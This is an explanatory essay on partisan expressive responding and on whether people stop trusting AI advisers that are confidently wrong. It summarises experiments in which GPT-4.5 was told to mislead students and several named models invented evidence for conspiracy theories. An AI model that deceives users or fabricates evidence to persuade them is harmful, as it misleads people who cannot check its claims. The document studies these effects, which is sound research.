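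They asked half of the sample which photograph came from which inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41% got it wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of non-voters. Some people had never seen the photographs, and a Trump voter who has to guess will naturally give Trump the bigger crowd. They asked the other half only which photograph had more people in it. On this question, 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters.

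The small error rates among other respondents suggest that carelessness explains only two or three points of the 15%. The rest is hard to explain except as loyalty, though this is probably no more than a few dozen people, and 85% of Trump voters gave the right answer. When Ross and Levy repeated the test some years later, Republicans again picked the wrong photograph more often than Democrats, but the effect was smaller, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024).

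Offering people money for correct answers can show how much they value this kind of cheering. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked 419 Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers flatter one party or the other, such as how casualties in Iraq had changed between 2007 and 2008. For each correct answer, about half of the participants were promised an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. On a scale from 0 for the most Republican answer to 1 for the most Democratic, the average gap on questions that divided the parties was 0.118 without the prize and 0.053 with it, a fall of 55%. Bullock and colleagues estimated that a correct answer was worth about 17 cents, so more than half of the gap may have come from people who would give up cheering for less than that.

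In a second experiment, with 795 partisans, payments for correct answers cut the gap by about 60%. Bullock and colleagues suspected that part of what remained came from people who knew they didn't know the answer. Someone who thinks two answers are equally likely loses nothing by choosing the one that flatters their party, however large the prize. So the researchers also paid some participants for saying "don't know", at a fifth to a third of the rate for a correct answer. In that group, the gap was about 80% smaller than among unpaid participants.

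The effect of payment varies with the subject. *Do you really believe that?*, a 2024 study, offered Republicans and Democrats money for accurate estimates. On global warming, their estimates were about equally accurate, with average errors of 3.3 and 2.9 degrees Fahrenheit, although the parties express very different attitudes to it. On race and crime, people's paid estimates matched the attitudes they had expressed.

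### Answers that people mean

Paying people is an imperfect test of sincerity, because those who distrust the researchers may give the answer they think the researchers want in order to get the money. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem in a study of the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. They ran four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, with nearly 14,000 responses in total.

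Their simplest test was to ask people to put their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. In another version, they added that some people choose answers they don't believe in order to praise or criticise somebody. Neither request had a detectable effect on Republicans' answers. Giving people a separate chance to say that electing Joe Biden was the wrong decision, in case they were using the fraud question to say so, made no difference either.

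Graham and Yair then let people answer without revealing their own view. They showed one group four statements, such as "I voted in the election", and asked only how many each person agreed with. Another group saw the same four plus the statement that Biden won only because of fraud. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the extra statement. This gave 52.7% of Republicans, compared with 55.0% when the researchers asked directly. The standard error on the difference between these two percentages is five points, so perhaps a tenth of Republicans could still have said they agreed without believing it.

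The study's most original test let people bet on a future event, so the payoff didn't depend on what the researchers thought was true. In late November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would still be president on 21 January. Everybody then chose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one valid if Trump was president that day and the other if Biden was. Only 20.9% of Republicans took the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who had predicted he would still be president were probably expressing support for him rather than a real belief. The following July, a rumour held that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9% predicted this with no money at stake and 14.5% when a $500 prize depended on the answer.

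Garrett, Bond and Nisbet reached a similar conclusion by surveying the same people eight times during and after the 2020 election season, asking them about falsehoods that the researchers had made up. Belief in invented smears against people's own side tended to be similar to belief in those against the other side. If people had only been cheering, they would have claimed to believe smears against the other side far more often. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, an account from Northwestern's CCPP, the university centre that Nisbet directs, says that people do believe them.

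Together, these findings rule out cheering as a general explanation of false political beliefs, at least for the 2020 election, but they don't show that people came to those beliefs by weighing evidence. In *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, which accompanies a Hear This Idea podcast interview, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that beliefs can work as signals because other people infer them from what we say and do. If holding a belief wins approval, some people will come to hold it sincerely, and so won't have to pretend.

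In their review *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman find the evidence that people answer surveys insincerely limited and ambiguous. But they suggest that the beliefs people report are often interchangeable justifications for a loyalty they already had. Williams similarly describes a "marketplace of rationalizations" in which people look for whoever supplies the best justifications.

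Graham and Yair also found that only about half of the people who endorsed the fraud claim were confident of it. The rest thought it was probably true. They were sincere, but a trusted adviser might have been able to change their minds.

### Asking without an audience

If people pass on claims to show loyalty to their side, they need others to see them do it. When someone asks a chatbot about the steel tariff in private, nobody learns which answer they wanted, so they win no credit with their side for believing a ridiculous one. They also lose no respect, so they don't face the pressure that Altay and colleagues found keeps most people from sharing fake news. According to an expressivist account in UConn Magazine, people keep sharing outrage because it earns them likes, but a conversation with a chatbot earns none.

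The contrast is less sharp for people who consult a chatbot to repeat what it tells them, like those in Verasight's poll who want to win arguments. They ask alone, but with an audience in mind. In one experiment in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, people who were offered up to a dollar for picking out the articles that members of their own party would like became worse at judging which articles were accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot for something to send to the family group may be in the same frame of mind before reading the answer.

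People also cheer for their party when hardly anyone is watching. The Trump voters who chose the emptier photograph were filling in a survey, and only strangers at a polling company would see their answers. Bullock and colleagues told their participants that nobody else would learn their scores. Some people evidently enjoy siding with their party even when they do it only for themselves, and they can get the same satisfaction from a private conversation with a chatbot. They can also enjoy hearing that they were right, which has nothing to do with parties. The man may be just as glad to hear that his back needs no doctor as to hear that foreigners pay the tariff.

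A more important difference between consulting and sharing is that people often act on the answer. Passing on a false story about vitamins does the sharer little harm, but taking the wrong dose may damage his health. So the evidence on sharing probably applies most to questions like the one on tariffs, whose answers people can only repeat or vote on, and least to questions about medicines.

### The price of a pleasant answer

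The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a theory that explains why the two questions differ. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argues that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and that they will hold a pleasing but false belief when they lose little by acting on it. He calls this rational irrationality. An investor who buys only the shares of patriotic companies may lose a lot of money. A voter who lets patriotism settle his view of tariffs loses almost nothing, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. Economists had long argued that voters have little reason to learn about politics, and Caplan adds that they also have little reason to think fairly about what they know. In his theory, voters sincerely believe what they say, which fits the findings of Graham and Yair.

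In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan took the payment experiments as new evidence that weak incentives are a major cause of political irrationality, and wrote that the size of the effects surprised even him. But the experiments fit his theory less well than he implied. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each question, and a few cents were enough to change their answers. This suggests that many of them already suspected the truth, whereas the voters in Caplan's theory have persuaded themselves that their false beliefs are true.

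The theory gives a simple rule for choosing between two AI advisers, one more accurate and the other more congenial, meaning that it agrees more with what the person already believes or wants. Let $p$ be the chance that the person's own belief decides the outcome, and $V$ what is at stake, in money. Let $d$ be the gap in accuracy that the person perceives between the two advisers, and $b$ what the pleasure of agreement is worth to them. Following the accurate adviser raises the chance of a right answer by $d$. A right answer is worth $V$, but only if the person's belief decides anything, which happens with probability $p$. In exchange, the person gives up $b$. So they pick the accurate adviser when

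$$p \times V \times d > b$$

Bullock and colleagues' model of a survey answer has the same form. In their model, a partisan gives the answer that favours the other party when

$$(1 + I) \times (q_{\text{other}} - q_{\text{own}}) > c$$

where $I$ is the payment for a correct answer and the 1 stands for the value of being honest. The two $q$s are the chances, in the partisan's own opinion, that the answer favouring each party is correct, and $c$ is the pleasure of cheering. So $1 + I$ corresponds to $V$, the difference between the $q$s to $d$, and $c$ to $b$. There is no $p$ because the participant's own answer always decides whether the participant gets the money.

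The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Decision | p | V | d | p × V × d | b | Adviser chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much paracetamol to take | 1 | $1,000 | 0.1 | $100 | $5 | Accurate |
| How to vote on tariffs | 0.0000001 | $10,000 | 0.1 | $0.0001 | $5 | Congenial |
| Paracetamol, when both advisers seem equally good | 1 | $1,000 | 0 | $0 | $5 | Congenial |
| Tariffs, when one adviser is plainly right and the other plainly wrong | 0.0000001 | $10,000 | 1 | $0.001 | $5 | Congenial |

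Both results are robust. With $1,000 at stake on the dose, the man would choose the accurate adviser even if he thought it only one percentage point better. For the vote, even if agreement were worth 17 cents to him instead of $5, the election would have to be worth $17 million to him personally before he chose the accurate adviser.

The voter's calculation changes if he cares about other people. Suppose a better tariff policy is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, and he values a stranger's dollar at ten cents. Then $V$ is $3 billion and $p \times V \times d$ is $30, which is more than $5. On these figures, a moderately unselfish voter should want the accurate adviser. But hardly anyone feels that a one-in-ten-million chance is worth $30. That may be how Caplan can think voters mostly mean well but reason badly.

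### Not caring and not being able to tell

People can choose the congenial adviser for two unrelated reasons. They may not care which adviser is right, because $p \times V$ is tiny, as in the vote on tariffs. Or they may not be able to tell which is right, because $d$ looks like zero to them even though the real gap is wide. The man in the third row of the table cares a great deal about his liver, but he sees no difference between the advisers, so he chooses the one he likes.

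Higher stakes should help people who don't care about being right. Offering money for accuracy, as some experimenters have also done with AI advice, makes a right answer worth more. But it does nothing for people who can't tell good advice from bad, because any sum multiplied by a $d$ of zero is still zero. They need feedback that shows which adviser has been right. Feedback does little for people who don't care, as the last row of the table shows.

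Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested whether paying people for accuracy reduces partisan bias when they have little prior knowledge. They took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals that few laypeople would have heard of, and rewrote half of them to say the opposite. In their first study, 350 American liberals and conservatives judged whether each statement was true. Some received a flat fee, and others gained ten cents for each right judgement and lost ten for each wrong one. The incentive reduced the partisan gap in judgements by about a third. A second study with 402 people raised the gain and loss to $1.50, and the gap shrank by only 22%. Participants' remaining bias cost them $7.20 each on average, more than half of the bonus they could have earned.

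People might have used their politics only to break ties when they were unsure. To test this, Stein and colleagues ran a third study in which 592 people neither won nor lost anything by rating a statement false. In one version, participants lost three times as much for wrongly rating a statement true as they earned for rightly doing so. People who were unsure should then have rejected more of the statements that suited their side. A large partisan gap remained, which suggests that many participants were confident as well as wrong.

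Across the first two studies, between 66% and 78% of the partisan gap remained when participants were paid, compared with less than half in Bullock and colleagues' experiments on more familiar facts. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that more of the gap would remain on less familiar facts, because payment can bring out what people know but can't supply knowledge they lack. People mostly ask AI advisers about things they don't know. Steyvers and colleagues' participants could barely tell right chatbot answers from wrong ones, so people may often see almost no difference in accuracy between two advisers.

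Research on people taking advice from one another has found similar results. In *Sincere or motivated?* (Zhang and Rand, 2023), 3,206 American partisans rated the accuracy of ten non-political headlines, such as one about a cardiologist who criticises the keto diet. They then saw a rating from a Republican or a Democrat and could revise their own. The adviser's rating was always the average given by professional fact-checkers, so participants did best to follow it whichever party the adviser belonged to. Democrats followed it less when it came from a Republican, while Republicans treated both parties' advice alike.

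Raising the maximum bonus for a rating from one cent to $10 had no significant effect on Democrats' bias against Republicans. Zhang and Rand had expected it to reduce the bias because they thought Democrats simply disliked agreeing with Republicans. Instead, Democrats wrongly believed that their own party was better at the task, and offering $10 for an accurate answer about which party was better didn't change that belief. But when participants learned that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, they revised their opinion of it substantially.

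Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023), in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, found that people can also learn from experience to trust reliable sources, whatever their party. In two experiments, Democrats and Republicans made estimates over many rounds, using information from members of either party. At first they trusted their own party more, and this bias was strongest among participants who felt most warmly towards their own party and most coldly towards the other. As they saw more evidence, the bias shrank or even reversed. They learned just as fast on political topics as on neutral ones.

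The rule treats pleasure and perceived accuracy as separate, but people may not. *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski in which a sham personality test randomly assigned more than 600 Americans to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Those on a team more readily accepted claims that flattered it, such as that Spain has won more Nobel Prizes than Greece. Because assignment was random, the teams can't have differed in what they knew, so the bias came from being on a team. Some participants may have been showing support for their team rather than stating a belief, as in the surveys. But if agreement makes an answer seem truer, a congenial adviser gains in two ways, because $b$ goes up and $d$ goes down. Feedback would then have to be clear enough to overcome a preference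 that people mistake for a judgement.

Researchers who knew the right answers gave all the feedback in these experiments, quickly and for free. Serious liver damage can take several days to show, so the man who took six grams of paracetamol might feel well the next day and conclude that the chatbot was right. On tariffs he would probably get no feedback unless he looked for it, and he has almost nothing to gain by looking.

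## Do people stop relying on an AI that is confidently wrong?

In Zhang and Rand's experiment, people revised their opinion of the other party once they saw who had been right. The man who asked about steel isn't shown whether his chatbot was right, so he may keep consulting it for years. Psychologists began testing how people respond to wrong advice from machines long before chatbots existed, but most of those machines were statistical formulas that gave one number at a time.

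### Advice that is a single number

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which nearly 2,400 people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In one study, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's forecasts or their own. Participants who had watched the model rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts, and they were less likely to bet on it. Yet the model was more accurate than people in all five studies, and 83% of participants who saw both kinds of forecast had seen the model do better. Seeing a human make larger errors discouraged participants much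 less.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people can also favour a machine. They asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them some advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound short of the truth. Some participants read that it came from other people, and some that it came from an algorithm. Both labels were accurate, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. Logg and colleagues then measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

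$$w = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), participants averaged 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. If the advice was 163 pounds, a participant who first guessed 143 would typically have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. Both groups moved too little, since the advice was the average of hundreds of guesses, which is usually more accurate than one person's guess.

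The two findings are compatible, as Logg and colleagues point out, because participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts also tended to choose the model. People seem to trust a machine more than a person at first, and to lose that trust quickly when they see the machine fail. Experience with forecasting can also make people too sure of their own judgment. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

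If people treated chatbots like this, they would soon drop a bad one, and perhaps some good ones too. But a chatbot, unlike a formula that puts a student in the wrong place, can explain at length why its wrong answer is right. Conversation might therefore hide errors, or it might expose them by giving the user more to check.

People can sometimes recognise a bad adviser from a single estimate, without being told the right answer. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people guessed the dates of historical events with the help of advisers who each gave a date and a range. Participants learned which advisers were better without any feedback. Someone who hears that the US constitution dates from 1450 can tell that the adviser is poor, and a range of several centuries shows that the adviser doesn't know the date.

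### Five conversations with the same adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop relying on a confidently wrong AI in conversation. They gave students 30 puzzles with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody drops a rock from a canoe into the pool. (It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the floating canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks.) The students got 49% of the puzzles right, about the same as guessing.

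Each student then discussed five of the puzzles, one at a time, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the adviser. The researchers gave the model an answer to defend each time, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Its record over the first four conversations varied by student. It defended the right answer all four times for some, twice for others and never for the rest. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the student. Students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation.

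The main measure was the share of students who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Some might have switched anyway, so Jones and colleagues calculated a chance baseline of $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the student's confidence before the conversation, from 0 to 1. The baseline falls from 50% for a student who has no idea to zero for one who is certain. The fifth conversation was about a puzzle that the student was especially unsure of. Average confidence was 21%, which puts the baseline at about 40%. That is probably too high, because people who answer the same question twice within an hour tend to repeat their answer, so the adviser's influence may have been larger than the comparison suggests.

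| Experiment | Feedback | Baseline | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students' least sure answers | Yes | 40% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: students' least sure answers | No | 39% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students' surest right answers | Yes | 3% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: students' surest right answers | No | 3% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
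| 4: online panel, confident answers | Yes | 5% | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The students adjusted when they got feedback, but in Experiment 1, 61% of them still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The same students rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them relied on an adviser they said they didn't trust.

Whether that was unreasonable depends on what they thought of the adviser beforehand. A student who is 21% confident has roughly a 60% chance of being right. If she starts with no opinion of the adviser, a standard rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record, gives it a one-in-six chance of being right next time. If they disagree, and their opinions are independent, its answer has only about a 12% chance of being correct, so she should keep her own. Now suppose she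 recognises the adviser as a chatbot and remembers that nine of ten earlier chatbot answers were right. After four more errors the record is nine out of 14, and the adviser's answer is slightly more likely to be right than hers. Students' earlier good experiences with chatbots may therefore explain part of the 61%.

Students may also have found some of the mistakes forgivable because they had made them too. In two of the four conversations, the always-wrong adviser defended an answer that the student had also given.

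### Without feedback

Experiment 2 was the same except that nobody told the students the correct answers. The adviser then persuaded 90% of students when it had always been right and 89% when it had always been wrong, so its record made no difference.

The two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison in Experiment 3, randomly assigning 420 students to feedback or no feedback. They also made persuasion harder by choosing as the fifth puzzle the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that puzzle, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the adviser that had always been right talked 67% of students out of a correct answer, and the one that had always been wrong talked 21% out of theirs. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference could easily be due to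 chance, so it is safest to conclude that the adviser's record didn't matter without feedback.

The students behind the 67% figure had calibrated their trust to the evidence, but this led them to give up something they knew. An adviser with a good record persuades people more easily both when it is right and when it is wrong, so calibrated trust makes a rare error more dangerous. The 21% deserves some caution because, although it didn't differ significantly from the 3% baseline, the result came close and the group had only about 50 students.

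Students who had no feedback still resisted many of the adviser's false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was defending the truth and 48% of the time if it wasn't. Yet even after resisting a false claim, they trusted the adviser just as much in the next conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They checked its claims fairly well but learned little about its reliability. In Sperber and colleagues' theory of epistemic vigilance, people must do both, because a bad adviser loses influence only if listeners remember its errors.

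Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint, supposedly from an AI assistant, that named an answer and gave no reason. With feedback, hints persuaded 25% of students when the assistant had always been right before and 6% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversations persuaded more students than bare hints, but a good record helped both by a similar proportion. The students seem to have learned how reliable the adviser's answers were, and rapport built up over several conversations seems to have added little.

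### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, American adults from an online panel talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant playing the adviser, and everyone got feedback. Participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human adviser's in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with what the participant already thought. In first conversations where participant and adviser disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the human persuaded 50%.

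A perfect record raised the AI's success in the fifth conversation from 55% to 90%, but raised human advisers' success only from 45% to 51%. Many of the human advisers didn't understand the answers the researchers had assigned them. When defending a true answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants could evidently learn that such an adviser had been right and still give their advice little weight. The experiment therefore compares an AI with a stranger who knows no more than the participant. It provides little evidence about the man's choice, which is between an AI and a pharmacist.

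Trust in the AI was high in the first conversation, before it had any record, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and relax as the adviser proved itself. After four correct answers, its success rose only from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant increase. People mostly lost trust when feedback showed errors, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had.

### Mistaken or lying?

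After the conversations in Experiment 1, students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, two explanations for the adviser's errors: that it had made mistakes, and that somebody had instructed it to mislead. They gave the first explanation 5.7 and the second 5.9 for the always-wrong adviser, and rated the two nearly equally for the other advisers too. The second explanation was correct, since GPT-4.5 had been instructed to mislead and could otherwise have answered the puzzles correctly.

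Students had little evidence of whether the AI was misleading them on purpose. Feedback showed that an answer was wrong but not why, and a model that invents facts sounds the same whether or not it does so deliberately. One clue was that an adviser guessing at random would have only a 1 in 16 chance of getting four two-option puzzles wrong. But many of these puzzles trick people, so an honest adviser with common misconceptions could also get four wrong in a row.

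How to respond to a wrong adviser depends on whether it is mistaken or lying. An adviser that is honestly wrong about physics may still be worth asking about tax, but if it is lying about everything, the best response to a two-option question is to pick the option it didn't recommend. According to Sperber and colleagues, listeners pay close attention to a speaker's motives, but these students couldn't tell what the adviser's motive was, despite four clear signs that something was wrong.

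### Who resisted, and how far the results apply

Students who said they enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade. Students who rated themselves expert in a subject were not, even though they did better on its puzzles. In transcripts from all four experiments, an adviser that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to persuade them, but the experiments did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause.

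The experiments have limits. The participants in the first three were undergraduates at one American university, and most were women. The puzzles have definite answers and don't involve anyone's loyalties, so people might respond differently to political questions. Jones and colleagues measured opinions straight after five short conversations in one sitting and, unlike some other experimenters, didn't pay participants for right answers. They also told the model never to give up its answer, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use might have backed down when the user objected.

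No commercial chatbot is wrong every time, which makes the results without feedback more worrying, if anything. People who don't mark an adviser down for being wrong four times out of four will hardly notice the difference between one that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 5% of the time. The results with feedback are harder to apply to everyday use, because real feedback is rarely so fast or clear. Someone who took bad career advice may never find out whether the advice or the job market was to blame.

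### Wording that carries a warning

Users would need less feedback if they could tell from an AI's answers which ones to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that a chatbot's default explanations barely help them do this. In their multiple-choice experiments, people also overestimated the models' accuracy, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Overruling the model didn't help, since participants were right on 33% of the questions where they did so, and the model was right on 39%.

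The researchers then gave 179 other people explanations that opened by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Each came in a long form, a short form and a form with no reasons, making nine versions in all. Participants were most confident after reading "sure", less confident after "somewhat sure" and least confident after "not sure". Longer versions also raised their confidence but didn't improve their judgement.

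The most useful result came from Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis of the ratings from this experiment. They kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, with cautious openings for low probabilities and confident openings for high ones. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a general warning about AI can't help them do.

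Wording that showed how sure the model was helped people judge when to doubt it, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they had nothing to replace the model's answer with. The warning may be worth more outside the laboratory, where a patient who hears that the chatbot isn't sure about a dose can phone a pharmacist. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, noted in its summary that chatbots at the time did not add such wording automatically. Participants believed the wording whether or not it matched the model's internal probability, so a chatbot that said "I am sure" without good reason would mislead them.

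### When the AI makes an accusation

People sometimes discount a confident AI, and can lose accuracy by doing so. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short personal accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation were true. About half were lies. A slider next to each account showed an AI lie detector's verdict, from certainly a lie to certainly true. The detector was fictitious. It was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and the researchers told each group its detector's accuracy.

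Participants then set a slider of their own. On a 100-point scale, their ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's when it classified an account as a lie, but only five points closer to "lie" when it classified an account as true. They sensibly followed the better detector more closely, but they departed further from either detector as it became more confident.

Part of that last effect may be an artefact of the scale. A confident verdict lies near one end, so a participant who moves only part of the way towards it ends up further from it than from a hesitant verdict near the middle. People who were only being cautious would then seem to be rejecting confidence. But this should apply equally to both kinds of verdict. Loconte and colleagues found that the gap grew with confidence only for accusations, so something about being told that a person was lying made people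 hold back.

People's caution made them less accurate than the better detector was by itself. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that detector scored 0.90 alone, and the people using it scored 0.76. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector alone scored 0.54, which is no real difference.

Two explanations seem likely. One is that people overrate their own ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they were better at it than the AI departed from its advice more, though most people do no better than chance. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on a model against another person than against themselves. The other is that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and that wrongly calling somebody a liar is serious. A slider gives no reasons, so it may not have been enough to overcome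 that reluctance.

The students with the physics puzzles did not have this reluctance, and they may have had less faith in their own skill. So the weight people give to an AI's confidence depends on what they would have to accept to agree with it, as well as on how often it has been right.

### Do true claims persuade better than false ones?

If people can judge arguments, as Mercier and Sperber believe, a speaker should find it easier to persuade them of a true claim than a false one. This truth advantage could protect users from an AI's false claims even when they can't judge the AI itself.

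In Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues did not find that true answers were more persuasive than false ones. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 82% of students when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. But these were the puzzles the students were least sure of. The researchers also combined conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's record couldn't confuse the result. Of these, 677 were with an AI. True answers persuaded people 81% of the time and false ones 71%. This advantage grew with people's initial confidence in their own answers, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%.

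This protects people who already know the answer. In these experiments, participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. So they were both confident and right on about 12 puzzles in 100. People presumably know their own lives better than they know the puzzle topics, but they usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of.

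Bare hints gave the truth no advantage, so its advantage seems to come from the arguments. Some false answers are hard to defend. One puzzle asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine. When the AI had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Concessions like this explain a little of the truth advantage, and leaving them out makes the overall result just miss statistical significance. The AI would also probably have given the true answers if nobody had assigned it a side, so it may have argued better for them because its training favoured them. If training has left a model with a false belief, the model could argue better for that belief than for the truth.

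Human advisers had a larger truth advantage than the AI. They won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while the AI won 78% and 63%. The difference in truth advantage wasn't significant, but Jones and colleagues suggest that more skilled persuaders may depend less on being right. If so, the advantage will shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied beliefs that people care about more. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief on a 100-point scale rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when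 it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

On average, then, the truth had no advantage. This agrees with the puzzle results, because Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for the truth among such people. But large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first study, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

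False arguments can work this well because an AI persuades largely by supplying facts, or what look like facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of 91,000 conversations, reports that models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with checkable claims, and that claims from the largest and newest models were often less accurate. Few users look anything up mid-conversation, so an invented fact is as persuasive as a real one.

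In their third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11. Sometimes the model started collecting true facts for a theory and ended up arguing against it. But it could also mislead people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In each of the first three studies, it raised belief by 5.1 to 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

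In the fourth study, the researchers told four newer models they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, lowering belief by 14 points. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, and frequent users changed theirs less. Frequent users may have learned caution from experience, but the study can't show that.

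People were also more careful about what they shared than about what they believed. Participants in the fourth study wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. When the AI had argued for the theory, public support rose by at most nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This fits Altay and colleagues' finding that people avoid sharing false stories because doing so makes others trust them less.

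Their followers would therefore see fewer falsehoods than the AI had persuaded people to believe. But someone who keeps a new belief private is also less likely to meet anyone who disputes it, and correction was effective in the first study. When the AI corrected its earlier false claims in a second conversation, participants' belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started.

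## Does having something at stake make people more careful?

Jones and colleagues didn't pay for right answers, so hardly anyone in those conversations lost anything by believing the AI. Higher stakes should help people who follow bad advice because they lose nothing by being wrong, but not people who can't tell that the advice is bad. Experiments that pay for accuracy can therefore suggest which of these reasons explains more of people's reliance on wrong AI advice.

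### Ten cents a question

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as which car a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. They could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that hardly any online text describes, and the model got them wrong almost every time. It answered that Monica drives a Fiat 500, for example, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

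In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using wrong answers that the model had given earlier. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people with it declined 3%.

The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In Study 2, everyone also rated their confidence after each question. The ratings might have encouraged guessing, so Study 3 left them out and reminded paid participants of the stakes on every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in search results.

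| Study | AI advice | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid | Right, unpaid | Right, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

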